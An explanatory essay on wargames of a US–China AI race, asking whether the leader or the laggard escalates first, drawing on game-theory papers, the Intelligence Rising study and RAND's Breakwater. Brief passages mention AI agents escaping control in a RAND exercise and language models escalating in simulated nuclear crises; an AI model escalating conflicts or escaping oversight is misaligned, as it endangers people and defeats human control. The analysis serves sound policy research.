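# Who escalates first in wargames of an AI race

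## The question and how a wargame tries to answer it

In a wargame of an AI race, people play rival governments, and sometimes rival companies, that compete to build transformative AI, meaning systems capable enough to shift wealth and military power between states. The rivals are usually the United States and China, and they usually compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Think tanks and university groups run these games partly to train officials and partly to learn about a situation that has never occurred.

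Wargames of an AI race might show which side attacks first. At any moment in the race, one side is closest to building the most advanced AI (the leader) and the other is behind (the laggard). Either could sabotage, threaten or bomb the other's AI programme. If laggards strike first, a leader should guard its data centres and try to seem harmless. If leaders strike first, the danger continues after somebody wins the race, and may even peak at that point.

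### Why either side might strike

Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), defines a preventive attack as the use of armed force, or related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. In an AI race, the targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, AI models or the people who build them.

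The laggard may escalate because it fears it will never catch up. Mueller's definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself, and a state with such a system might pull further ahead every month. A laggard that believes this sees a choice between fighting now and being defeated later, and no longer considers peace on today's terms possible. Mueller compares this to Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He also points out that threats to retaliate in kind work badly against a losing side, which may gladly accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damaging the stronger one.

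The side that is behind in the race may have good reason not to attack, because it can copy the leader. Mueller suggests that China might let American firms do the expensive early development, steal what it can, and count on putting the technology to use faster. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research China hoped to steal.

The leader has a reason to escalate because the first state to reach AGI holds only a temporary monopoly, during which it is at its strongest relative to everyone else. An attack on the rival's programme will never be easier or more likely to work, and each month of delay brings the rival closer to having the same tools.

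The table illustrates the two comparisons with a made-up example in which each side rates every outcome from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Other ratings would give other answers.

| Invented payoffs | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and what it fears happens | 10 (60% likely): the rival's lead becomes permanent | 40 (70% likely): the rival catches up |
| Waits, and it does not happen | 80 (40% likely) | 100 (30% likely) |
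| Attacks, and the attack works | 70 (50% likely) | 85 (80% likely) |
| Attacks, and the attack fails | 20 (50% likely) | 15 (20% likely) |

For the laggard, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 on average, and attacking is worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45. So it attacks, even though the attack fails half the time and the outcome it likes best is one in which nobody attacks. If the chance of a permanent lead were below 50%, waiting would be worth more.

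For the leader, waiting is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 15 = 71, so it attacks too. Suppose it instead holds off for a year while the laggard scatters and hides its computers, and the chance of a successful attack falls from 80% to 40%. Attacking is then worth only 43, so the leader would no longer choose it. A leader that foresees this has to decide whether to attack before its chance of success falls.

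A credible promise changes both results. Suppose the leader promises to share the gains from AGI and leave the laggard's government alone, so that the leader's permanent lead is worth 50 to the laggard instead of 10. The value of waiting then rises to 62, and waiting beats attacking. Waiting is still better for the laggard if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep its word is above about 29%. Now suppose the laggard promises to accept inspected limits on military uses, so that being caught up with is worth 80 to the leader instead of 40. Waiting is then worth 86 to the leader, compared with 71 for not waiting, and it remains the better choice if the leader thinks the chance that the laggard will keep its word is above about 46%.

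Making a promise credible is harder. Mueller thinks that inducements work best when the benefits keep flowing and stop on bad behaviour, so that a country that breaks the deal loses something every day. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND proposes that Washington and Beijing formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, but concedes that they trust each other too little for the commitment to solve the problem alone. He would add better intelligence about the rival and sturdier defences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience, which requires no trust. In the invented example, the laggard waits if defences cut its chance of success from 50% to below 36%.

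Promises help only if fear drives the attack. In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so even a promise it fully believes gives it no reason to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and attacks only because it doubts the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, classify the race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) as a trust dilemma. They reason that if a technology is decisive enough to be worth racing for, the race itself threatens survival, through great-power war or loss of control over the AI. They are writing about the decision to race, but the distinction also applies to the decision to attack.

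### What theorists have predicted

Two papers predict sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will use preventive sabotage against a rival that bids for sole control of the most powerful AI, ranging from covert operations that spoil the training of a model to physical damage to data centres. They hope that the expectation of sabotage will deter anyone from making the bid, and they call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory paper for RAND, Root (2026) first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both would grow fastest if both cooperated, but sabotage is each side's best choice, so both sabotage. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated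 play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each one makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he counts dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or an AI that escapes control.

Neither prediction settles who goes first. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer, since on their account the state that fears being left behind sabotages first, whichever country that is. In their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the United States might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China came close to superintelligence, and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to the United States. In Root's opening model, the two sides choose at the same moment, as in any one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so nobody is first. His result on repeated play is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier in textbook game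 theory, where a player who cheats in one round can be punished in the next.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a related model that is even less help on this point. Its two countries cannot attack each other. They choose only whether to develop at a baseline pace or to go faster by skimping on safety. The country that gets AGI first collects a payoff A, and the other gets a payoff B from adopting it later. Each tends to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks it sees in rushing. The countries start out identical, so neither is ahead or behind until the race is over.

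The RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the variables that push a state towards preventive war and works through scenarios. The version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one, which suggests that the leader is more likely to escalate first.

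Others doubt that either side would have much reason to attack. Mazarr objects to the sabotage prediction, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or know reliably how far along its rival was. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there would be no single moment at which a laggard must act or lose. James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, coming second is bad but survivable. In the invented table, if the laggard's payoff when its rival gains a permanent lead rises from 10 to 40, waiting is worth 56, well above the value of attacking.

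But Fearon's point offers protection only if presidents and generals believe it. Mueller replies, in effect, that what leaders expect of AGI matters more than what AGI can do, and equations cannot supply those expectations. Someone has to estimate the probabilities in the table above. A wargame is meant to fill this gap by putting people in the leaders' position and recording what they choose.

### First at what?

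Counting first moves requires deciding which acts count as escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage up to broader hostilities. A simpler version with four rungs is enough for comparing games. The last column of the table below follows one game, again invented, in which the two sides take turns escalating.

| Rung | Examples | First to do it in the invented game |
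|---|---|---|
| Spying and theft | Copying a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), recruiting a rival's engineers | Laggard, month 2 |
| Cyber sabotage | Corrupting a training run, cutting power to a data centre | Leader, month 5 |
| Threats and blockade | An ultimatum, a naval cordon that stops chip shipments | Laggard, month 7 |
| Armed attack | Missiles on data centres | Leader, month 8 |

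The laggard escalated first in this game if theft or blockade counts as escalation, but the leader did if the measure is sabotage or missiles. The answer can depend on the definition in real games too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the role-play game Intelligence Rising, spying was widespread, while military action often came from the losing bloc.

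The order of the rungs on the escalation ladder is open to argument, because a secret operation that ruins a year of training may do more harm than a public threat that comes to nothing. People can also disagree about where escalation begins. Mueller leaves the tools of normal peaceful competition out of his definition of preventive attack, which seems sensible, though a state that is behind in the race may object. Abraham and colleagues note that successive US administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep critical technology from competitors. Someone playing China could reasonably treat those measures as the opening move and everything afterwards as a reply.

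Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who escalated first. Mueller observes that no state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but quieter attacks might never be traced. The first hostile act may therefore come months before the first one the victim notices. A team that launches the first open strike may be responding to real sabotage by its rival, or to a failed training run that it mistook for sabotage. The lead can also change hands during a game. If a team is ahead when it starts planning an attack but behind when it carries it out, anyone who records only the final standings will wrongly count it as an attack by the trailing team.

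### What a wargame is

In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, or for one side against an opponent the organisers control, and then face the consequences. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based wargame that usually lasts a few hours. Each team starts with a briefing on its role, its resources and what it knows about the others. The rules may also give it a victory condition, a goal it must reach to win. The teams talk among themselves, negotiate with each other and choose their actions, often in secret. The facilitator, who runs the game, then decides the results of those actions, tells the players and starts the next turn.

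The facilitator has considerable influence over first moves. If a team tries to sabotage a rival's data centre in the second turn, the facilitator must decide whether the attempt works, how much it delays the victim, and whether the victim finds out who did it. Some facilitators roll dice or consult a table of odds, and others use their judgement. If the facilitator rules that early sabotage succeeds unnoticed, every team learns that sabotage is worthwhile. Victory conditions also influence first moves. A team that can win only by reaching AGI first has little reason to accept second place, even if the rules make second place safe.

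Four designs recur, and they differ in who, or what, chooses the rival's actions.

In a two-sided game, people play both rivals. Either side can escalate first, when and for whatever reason it chooses, so the game can show which one does. A handful of games with different players isn't enough to reliably estimate how often each side escalates first.

In a one-sided exercise, people play a single government, and the organisers or a program supply everything else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which the players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. In the second turn, the organisers told them that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in which members of two congressional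 committees played the US government. A program trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. The scenario opened with a Chinese military exercise that in effect quarantined Taiwan, so the organisers had put China on the blockade rung before anyone took a turn. A one-sided exercise can show when one government's advisers would strike and how they would respond to an attack, but it cannot show whether the rival would have struck first.

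In a randomised experiment, the organisers assign players by chance to versions of a scenario that differ in one respect. For example, half might read that their country is a year ahead in the AI race, and half that it is a year behind. If the groups are large enough and attack at different rates, the difference comes from being ahead or behind rather than from differences between the people in each group. This makes it the best design for isolating the effect of position on the choice to attack, but the scenario is thin because the player usually reads a page of text and has no live opponent.

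Some wargames use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play the states. Organisers can replay a crisis hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which would be impractical with human players. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses recent experiments that put such models into simulated nuclear crises and produced alarming headlines. These simulations can show how often a given model escalates first and what triggers it, but they are at best indirect evidence of what a human government would do.

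## Intelligence Rising: 43 role-play games of rival states and companies

Intelligence Rising is a game in which people play the governments of the United States and China and one large technology company from each country. It began as an unscripted role-play in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge played out a future of AI with two researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The session ended badly, according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page about the game. Over the next two years Avin and his collaborators held more than 30 such events, for groups of 3 to 70 people. Players picked their own roles and could try anything. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) admit in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* that this freedom made it hard to find patterns across games.

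So in September 2019 the team fixed the cast and wrote rules for research. When the pandemic came, it moved the game online and added formal conditions for winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games of this online version, though in some of them the players sat in one room with laptops. (The documentary in SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), a festival listing, has the same title but follows a wargame by another designer, Marc Warner.)

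### How a game runs

Most games have 8 to 12 players, two or three to a team. Two teams play governments and two play companies, with Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. The players act as presidents, ministers and chief executives and try to do what those people would do. Each turn covers two years and takes about half an hour, so a four-hour session reaches the 2030s.

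Each turn opens with negotiation. Then every team commits to its moves without seeing anyone else's. Each team gets two policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI talent to research projects, openly or in secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, announces the public results and tells each team privately how its secret moves went.

A policy action can be anything the players can describe, such as a tax, a bribe, a treaty or a naval blockade. What a team can achieve depends on four scores. Soft power covers persuasion, legislation and reputation, hard power is armed force, and cyber power is hacking and defence against it. The fourth score, the budget, can be spent on talent or on raising the other three. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice for an action, and a five or a six counts as a success, so each die succeeds one time in three. If each point a team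 spends adds one die, three points give at least one success about 70% of the time and seven points about 94%, so a team that has saved its points can be fairly sure of doing some damage.

Research follows a technology tree, in which each discovery opens the way to the next. One branch covers AI that works with language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New discoveries unlock products, which earn money, and capabilities, which add power. Automated propaganda, for example, adds a point of soft power. The designers call the two systems at the top of the tree radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a broad set of specialised systems that together can do much the same work.

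According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, a team wins if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services. Everyone loses if anyone develops either system without enough safety work, or if the score for global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. A final dice roll determines whether a new system is safe. Several teams often finish their systems on the last turn, in which case each rolls separately, and everyone loses if any of the systems is unsafe.

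The facilitator still decides a lot, including how an attack turns out and how much safety research is enough. Some rulings differ by country. The Chinese government can usually take over Tencent, but an American government trying to nationalise Alphabet must pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. The American team also faces an election every two turns, which dice weighted by events decide, while the Chinese team faces none.

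### Who played, and how three memories became a study

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. They facilitated 20, 19 and 15 games respectively, some of them together. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to know and worry about AI risk, with 20 to 60 people in each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurance companies. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States, and eight were entirely remote.

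In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance, and in 15 others more than half were training to do so. Judging by the list of groups, hardly any players had served in a government during a military crisis, the experience most relevant to who would attack whom.

The evidence for what happened in the games comes mostly from the facilitators' memories. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, describing its early, middle, late and final stages and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, including espionage and military action or threats. They completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. For the other 26, they relied on memory and, in some cases, a report they had written for the client.

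Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had facilitated none of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of his own forms. Each facilitator then separately answered three questions, one of which asked what storylines and player behaviour kept recurring. Saeri put the answers on a shared online board, and the three facilitators sorted them into clusters and agreed on names. Answering separately was sensible because it stopped one confident person from setting the list. But the three acknowledge that they had been swapping lessons from their games for years, and answering separately can't do much about that.

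### What the runner-up did

In "quite a few games", the facilitators write, the bloc in second place (a government and its company) launched an attack to keep the front-runner from achieving transformative AI. The attackers were sometimes China and Tencent, and sometimes the United States and Alphabet or Microsoft. The facilitators labelled this result "Bad losers" in their table, under the heading "Races are destabilising".

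These blocs formed without instruction. The Chinese government and its company usually planned their turns at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government had to spend its early turns persuading its companies to cooperate, and the companies often acted without its knowledge.

Both blocs attacked from second place, which is the study's best evidence that position matters. If only the Chinese teams had done so, the attacks might just reflect how British and American players imagine a Chinese government. But the study does not report how many attacks each bloc made, so Chinese attacks could have outnumbered American ones ten to one.

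"Attack" covers hostile acts of varying severity. In the table's example, China and Tencent learn, from public research or spying, that Alphabet is pursuing transformative AI, and they launch a hacking operation to halt the project or, failing that, to be in a position to steal the result. The facilitators also saw more severe attacks, including troop deployments, open fighting, autonomous weapons and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In their experience, fighting never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres, deprived the players of talent and safety research, and pushed whoever was left to deploy an AI system in a hurry.

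Armed force seldom played a large part before the last turns, and when it did, the cause was usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. Attacks may have come late partly because the leading teams chose not to wait. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it. A team that is behind therefore has little reason to hope for a pause, and the time just before deployment is its last chance to stop its rival.

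When both governments left AI to the companies, American companies tended to take the lead and neglect safety, and China sometimes responded with violence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that this was more common when two American companies were racing each other. A Chinese team in that position is behind, but it might attack because it expects a careless company to build something nobody can control. To avoid that attack, the leader would have to slow down and show its safety work, and promises about the rival's future status might not help.

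### Spying, Taiwan and broken agreements

Below the level of open attack, it is not useful to ask who moved first, because nearly everyone spied from the early turns on. Governments spied more than companies did, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Players hacked rivals to steal or sabotage research, and some used older methods, such as bribing Chinese employees of Western AI companies. Most teams did this in secret while denouncing it in public. A player who later launched an open attack could often point to an earlier theft.

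In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military ended up invading and seizing the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The seizure badly set back American and other Western AI companies, and it sometimes helped China if China could get the factories running again. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and they made the teams more suspicious of each other.

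An invasion of Taiwan is an armed attack, and it would be the first one in many of the games where it occurred. It is harder to say whether it counts as a laggard striking first, because the study puts it in a separate cluster from the "bad losers" and does not record which bloc led in AI when the troops landed. American companies often led, so China was more likely to be the laggard. But the target was a third party, and China might have invaded while it was ahead to get chips for its own data centres.

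Few games produced a treaty to slow transformative AI or develop it jointly, and in those that did, defection was common. The rules include an optional check in which the facilitator secretly asks each team, after signing, whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the signatories put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team cheats, and here, by contrast, it is a strong team with significant AI research resources, probably because a team with no hope of developing transformative AI gains little from a secret project. Treaties that players drafted in a hurry near the end often collapsed this way and led to hacking or fighting in the closing minutes.

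The escalation ladder does not include breaking a treaty, which hurts nobody directly. But if a laggard bombs a data centre because the leader has secretly resumed a banned project, calling the laggard the first to escalate omits the treaty violation that led to the attack.

Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, which surprised the facilitators. The bloc that was behind in AI could then steal the leader's work on the final turn, even when the companies and government on the leading side had pooled their defences. In some games this led to mutual attacks, and in others to negotiation. In some, nobody reacted, so both blocs deployed their systems and rolled dice to see whether they were safe.

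The rules make this mismatch more likely. China can nationalise its companies more easily, and in one of the study's examples, taking over Baidu gives it a decisive advantage in cyber power. The American companies have an advantage in AI talent. When one side is stronger in research and the other in hacking, a game will often end with a theft. Something similar might happen in reality, but the games are weak evidence that it would.

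The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up armies. Players could build cyber power in secret but had to build armies in public. They also seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms, which may be why so many of the first hostile acts were hacks.

### Why the facilitators think laggards attack

Running the games made the three facilitators more worried about war. In their account, players believe transformative AI gives its owner, or its first owner, a decisive strategic advantage, so a state without it would survive on the winner's terms. Without a treaty that sets out what happens to the other states afterwards, the losing side can't rule out losing its form of government for good. It therefore sees the rival's deployment as a threat to its existence and feels justified in attacking to prevent it.

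The facilitators often saw strong safety efforts come to nothing because the side that was behind started a conflict anyway. Fear of accidents alone doesn't explain these attacks, because the attackers weren't worried that the AI would malfunction. In the games, a transformative AI built by China spreads Chinese values and one built in the United States spreads Western ones, and a system that works perfectly locks in the winner's values even more firmly.

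So the leader might prevent the attack by making defeat bearable for the laggard. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical in any future where one AI system becomes dominant. Without it, they think dangerous escalation becomes much more likely. With the opening section's invented payoffs, such a promise was enough to make the laggard wait. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western states keep their independence, because the alternative in many games was a catastrophe.

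The facilitators acknowledge that the first state to build transformative AI could break its earlier promises. China, for example, might promise to let Western states build their own and then change its mind. To prevent this, the facilitators say, the promise would have to be built into the AI systems, and inspectors would have to be able to check that it was there. Rivals would need to cooperate on their most sensitive technology to an unprecedented degree. The facilitators also point to territorial disputes. Russia is trying to annex parts of other states, China claims Taiwan, and a pledge to respect everybody's autonomy would require governments to drop aims they have held for decades.

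"Autonomy" needs a definition. For example, China might refuse to let the West build its own AI systems and offer Chinese ones instead, with Chinese rules on censorship and surveillance. A Western government might well decide that a country that depends on such systems is not autonomous, and attack in response.

The case for guarantees rests on the facilitators' reasoning about why players attacked. They describe no game in which a guarantee of autonomy stopped an attack. The closest evidence comes from the few games with treaties, but those treaties mostly concerned the pace of research, and players often broke them. Games with early cooperation usually went better, as did games in which the players paused before the last step. But players who cooperate early may just be more peaceful, so this doesn't show what a treaty would do between hostile teams. The organisers could easily run a cleaner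 test by starting half the games with a credible autonomy treaty in force and seeing whether the runner-up attacks less.

### One game, turn by turn

Gruetzemacher and three players described one online game in detail, including the order of moves, which the summary of the 43 games leaves out. It was probably one of the 43, since the study's list includes remote games that Gruetzemacher ran for training groups in February 2021 and March 2022. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The China player had played before.

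*Opening turns.* Alphabet led in AI because it had the most AI talent and spent part of its budget hiring more. China began with five points of cyber power to the American team's four. The China player noticed that a three-point lead would win the game and secretly put large resources into cyber power from the first turn. China rolled badly for two rounds, but its investment grew into a large advantage. In public, China complained about the speed of AI progress and pressed the United States and Alphabet to share their knowledge, warning that it would otherwise have to build up its own capabilities.

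In the middle turns, the American players spent six years of game time securing a treaty. Under the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where they negotiated, the United States promised to police Alphabet, China promised to police Tencent, and all sides agreed to publish their safety research. Companies that nobody was playing carried on regardless, which the American team had not expected. Meanwhile, Chinese posturing off Taiwan led to a clash in which each navy sank a ship. It died down quickly because the treaty talks depended on peace. The China player also rewrote the draft treaty, leaving out a line that required China to give up a point of cyber power and promise not to hack. The American negotiator was in a hurry and signed without noticing.

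By the late turns, China was close to winning on cyber power alone. To stop it, the American team agreed to look away while Alphabet researched autonomous cyber weapons, which the treaty banned. Alphabet used the opening to pursue AGI. Its player reasoned that if anybody was going to do it, it should be Alphabet, which had the most talent and the best safety record. The player wanted to keep the project secret but didn't understand how secret research worked and announced it to everyone. The American team had already used both its actions for the turn and could not intervene.

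China responded with three points of hard power and seven of cyber power. It attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California, damaged its servers and used the rest of its cyber power to block an American military response. The strike left Alphabet with only one unit of talent to complete AGI, and the roll failed.

The American players felt guilty about the treaty. They tried to place their country under a Chinese-led coalition, but the dice roll failed and Congress did not pass the bill. The American president then ordered a strategic nuclear strike on China, larger than the attack on California, to cripple its technology companies and hackers. The strike failed because China's cyber forces were too widely scattered. China won, spent years checking its safety procedures, successfully deployed comprehensive AI services and imposed its rule on the world.

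| Hostile step | Who took it first | Ahead in AI | Ahead in cyber power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying or theft | Nobody, in the published accounts | Alphabet | China |
| Military pressure, around Taiwan | China | Alphabet | China |
| Breach of the treaty | United States and Alphabet | Alphabet | China |
| Sabotage and armed attack on an AI company | China | Alphabet | China |
| Nuclear strike | United States | Unclear after Alphabet's failed roll | China |

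The side that was behind in AI made the first threat and the first attack on a rival's programme, which fits the "bad losers" finding. But China was hardly desperate, because it was about to win by another route. Its player wrote afterwards that the strike both protected the world and contained the United States, and that Alphabet's breach of the treaty gave China a justification that other countries would find hard to question. That sounds like a strong player seizing an opportunity. The player had also entered the game expecting the others to be kind people who cared about AI safety, and had planned to exploit this, partly for fun and partly to teach them a lesson about trusting ruthless partners.

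Gruetzemacher, the facilitator, also influenced the escalation. The China player had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher said in a private call that the world would condone military force. The player then openly attacked American soil. Gruetzemacher may have been right about how other countries would react, but an equally well-informed facilitator might have said that bombing California would bring immediate nuclear retaliation, and the player would then probably have kept to cyberattacks.

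The accounts disagree about how realistic the game was. Gruetzemacher thought that Alphabet could plausibly have kept its project secret, and that he should have rolled dice to decide whether it did, but the move took him by surprise. The China player doubted that real governments would ever know so clearly that a company was building AGI. Both comments cast doubt on the trigger for the attack, because a side that is behind can only strike at the last moment if it can tell when that is.

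### How much of the result comes from the design

The study gives no numbers for attacks. "Quite a few" of 43 could mean 8 games (19%) or 20 (47%), which would suggest quite different levels of danger. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* summarised the finding in 2025 by saying that governments that see themselves as falling behind "sometimes" resort to military action. The 17 forms contain rankings for military action and espionage, so a rough tally of those games was possible, but the study doesn't include one. A tally would not settle who moved first, because a high ranking for military action does not show who started it.

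A more serious problem is that the category covers attacks "to prevent the front-runner from achieving" transformative AI, so it can only include attacks by laggards. The facilitators' table has no matching category for a leader's attacks on a rival that is catching up, so the study can't show whether leaders strike first. Leaders may never have made such attacks, or the facilitators may have filed them under cyberwarfare or under the general tendency of states to pile up power.

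The rules also cut short the period when a leader would have the most reason to attack. Games typically end once transformative AI appears, with a roll for safety and some narration. Burdette and Demelash thought a state guarding a monopoly on AGI was the more likely attacker, but players in Intelligence Rising normally don't play that state for long. The game can show that laggards attack before transformative AI appears, but it provides very little evidence about what winners do afterward.

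The game's incentives also encourage a losing team to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is in effect another's loss. On the last turn, a team that cannot finish its own AI in time will lose if it waits, because the rival wins if its system is safe and everyone loses if it is unsafe. An attack gives the team some chance of winning, however small. If the attack pushes global stability to zero, the team loses, but it would have lost anyway. A real government in second place would still have its cities and economy to lose in a war, but the victory conditions award nothing for keeping them.

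Despite these incentives, the American team in the game above offered to submit to China rather than risk the world. One of its players wrote that everyone losing was clearly worse than another team winning, but admitted setting that thought aside because the game was meant to be competitive. The same player asked for a version in which all the teams could win together. The finding would be much stronger if the runner-up still attacked in such a version.

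The games' fixed length may also partly explain why attacks cluster in the closing minutes. With four to six turns, everyone knows roughly when the game will end, and a team that attacks on the last turn will never face a trade embargo or a war of revenge. Cooperation tends to break down at the end of games with a known last round, whatever their subject.

The designers say they wanted the game to be dramatic. In the free-form version, Avin and colleagues advised players that about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. If players of the later version followed the same advice, a game in which four teams each took two actions in each of five turns would include about four such long shots among its 40 actions. The designers also made AI progress faster than their own best estimates, partly to jolt the players and partly so that the politics of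 the game would still look familiar. Faster progress leaves a team that is behind less time for diplomacy. The designers were later surprised to find that the game's pace was closer to reality than their estimates, so this choice looks less distorting now than it did in 2019.

The three facilitators designed the game, judged its outcomes, recalled it afterwards and wrote the paper. They list all of this as a limitation, and add that they are similar in age, gender and academic background and may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Their role as judges probably matters most. A facilitator who believes that races end in war will tend to rule that provocations are serious and that attacks work, which makes war more likely in the game. The game is also meant to teach. One of the aims CSER lists for it is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to the players,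 and a peaceful game serves that aim less well.

The remaining weakness is the players, most of whom were young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. Presumably nearly everyone who played Xi Jinping was guessing how he would act, without inside knowledge. Players were visibly more comfortable in Western roles, and even Americans had trouble switching from a Democratic to a Republican president in the same session. Yet players usually portrayed China as steadier than the United States and at least as careful about AI safety. If that portrayal is too kind, real Chinese leaders might attack sooner than the players did, but if the players exaggerated China's fear of Western domination, real leaders might attack later or not at all. People who had worked in the Chinese government would be better able to judge which is true, but none appear in the list of groups that played.

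The rules give any player in second place a strong incentive to attack. The finding shows that players will respond to that incentive, but not whether real governments face it.

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues excludes every game that used the "policy tree", a 2023 addition that draws on recent research into how governments could regulate advanced AI. In the games the study covers, government players struggled to think of useful regulation and mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Players with a ready list of policies might find something to do other than attack, so games with the policy tree could well go differently. CSER says evaluations of the game are on the way, based on surveys before and after play, observation during play and the facilitators' assessments.

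## Other games in which people played both rivals

Intelligence Rising's facilitators had no category for a leader that attacks a rival who is catching up, and the games usually end when transformative AI appears, so nobody plays a state with a monopoly for long. RAND has built two games that could fill these gaps. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, runs a third series, in which one person plays the AI.

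### Breakwater

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about the United States and China on the way to AGI. It starts from the worry that either country, or both, might attack parts of the other's AI industry by military force, cyberattack or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft. RAND mentions securing a lead and keeping the rival from reaching AGI first as motives. A country could have either motive whether it was ahead or behind, so an attack by the leader would count as a result in Breakwater.

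RAND's definition also roughly sets where escalation begins. States spy on each other in peacetime, so stealing a model's weights probably doesn't count as escalation, and export controls probably don't either. Cyber sabotage is the first act that clearly does. If a laggard stole a model and the leader responded by wrecking the laggard's next training run, the leader would be the first to escalate under this definition.

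The designers want to learn what conditions lead competitors to take preventive action, and what stabilizes or destabilizes the competition. They also ask how players' beliefs about the direction and speed of AI progress affect their strategy and willingness to take risks. Formal models have trouble with that last question. Root, for example, fixes the payoffs in advance, and mutual sabotage follows from them. People in a game have to guess how close the rival is, often from poor information.

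Poor information can cause an attack even when every player reasons well. The invented laggard in the opening section attacks once it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to gain a permanent lead. Suppose it starts at 10%, and a spy whose reports are right four times in five says the leader is about to succeed. The laggard should raise its estimate to 31% and keep waiting. A second, independent report raises the estimate to 64%, and the laggard attacks. In about one such case in three, both reports are wrong and the leader was not close. If the two spies were repeating the same rumour, the estimate should have stayed at 31%, below the laggard's own threshold for attacking.

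A team that believes AGI is near also has more reason to attack. If the leader is 12 months from AGI and the laggard 18, sabotage that delays the leader by a year lets the laggard get there first by six months. If AGI is ten years away, the leader has most of a decade after the same sabotage to rebuild and retaliate.

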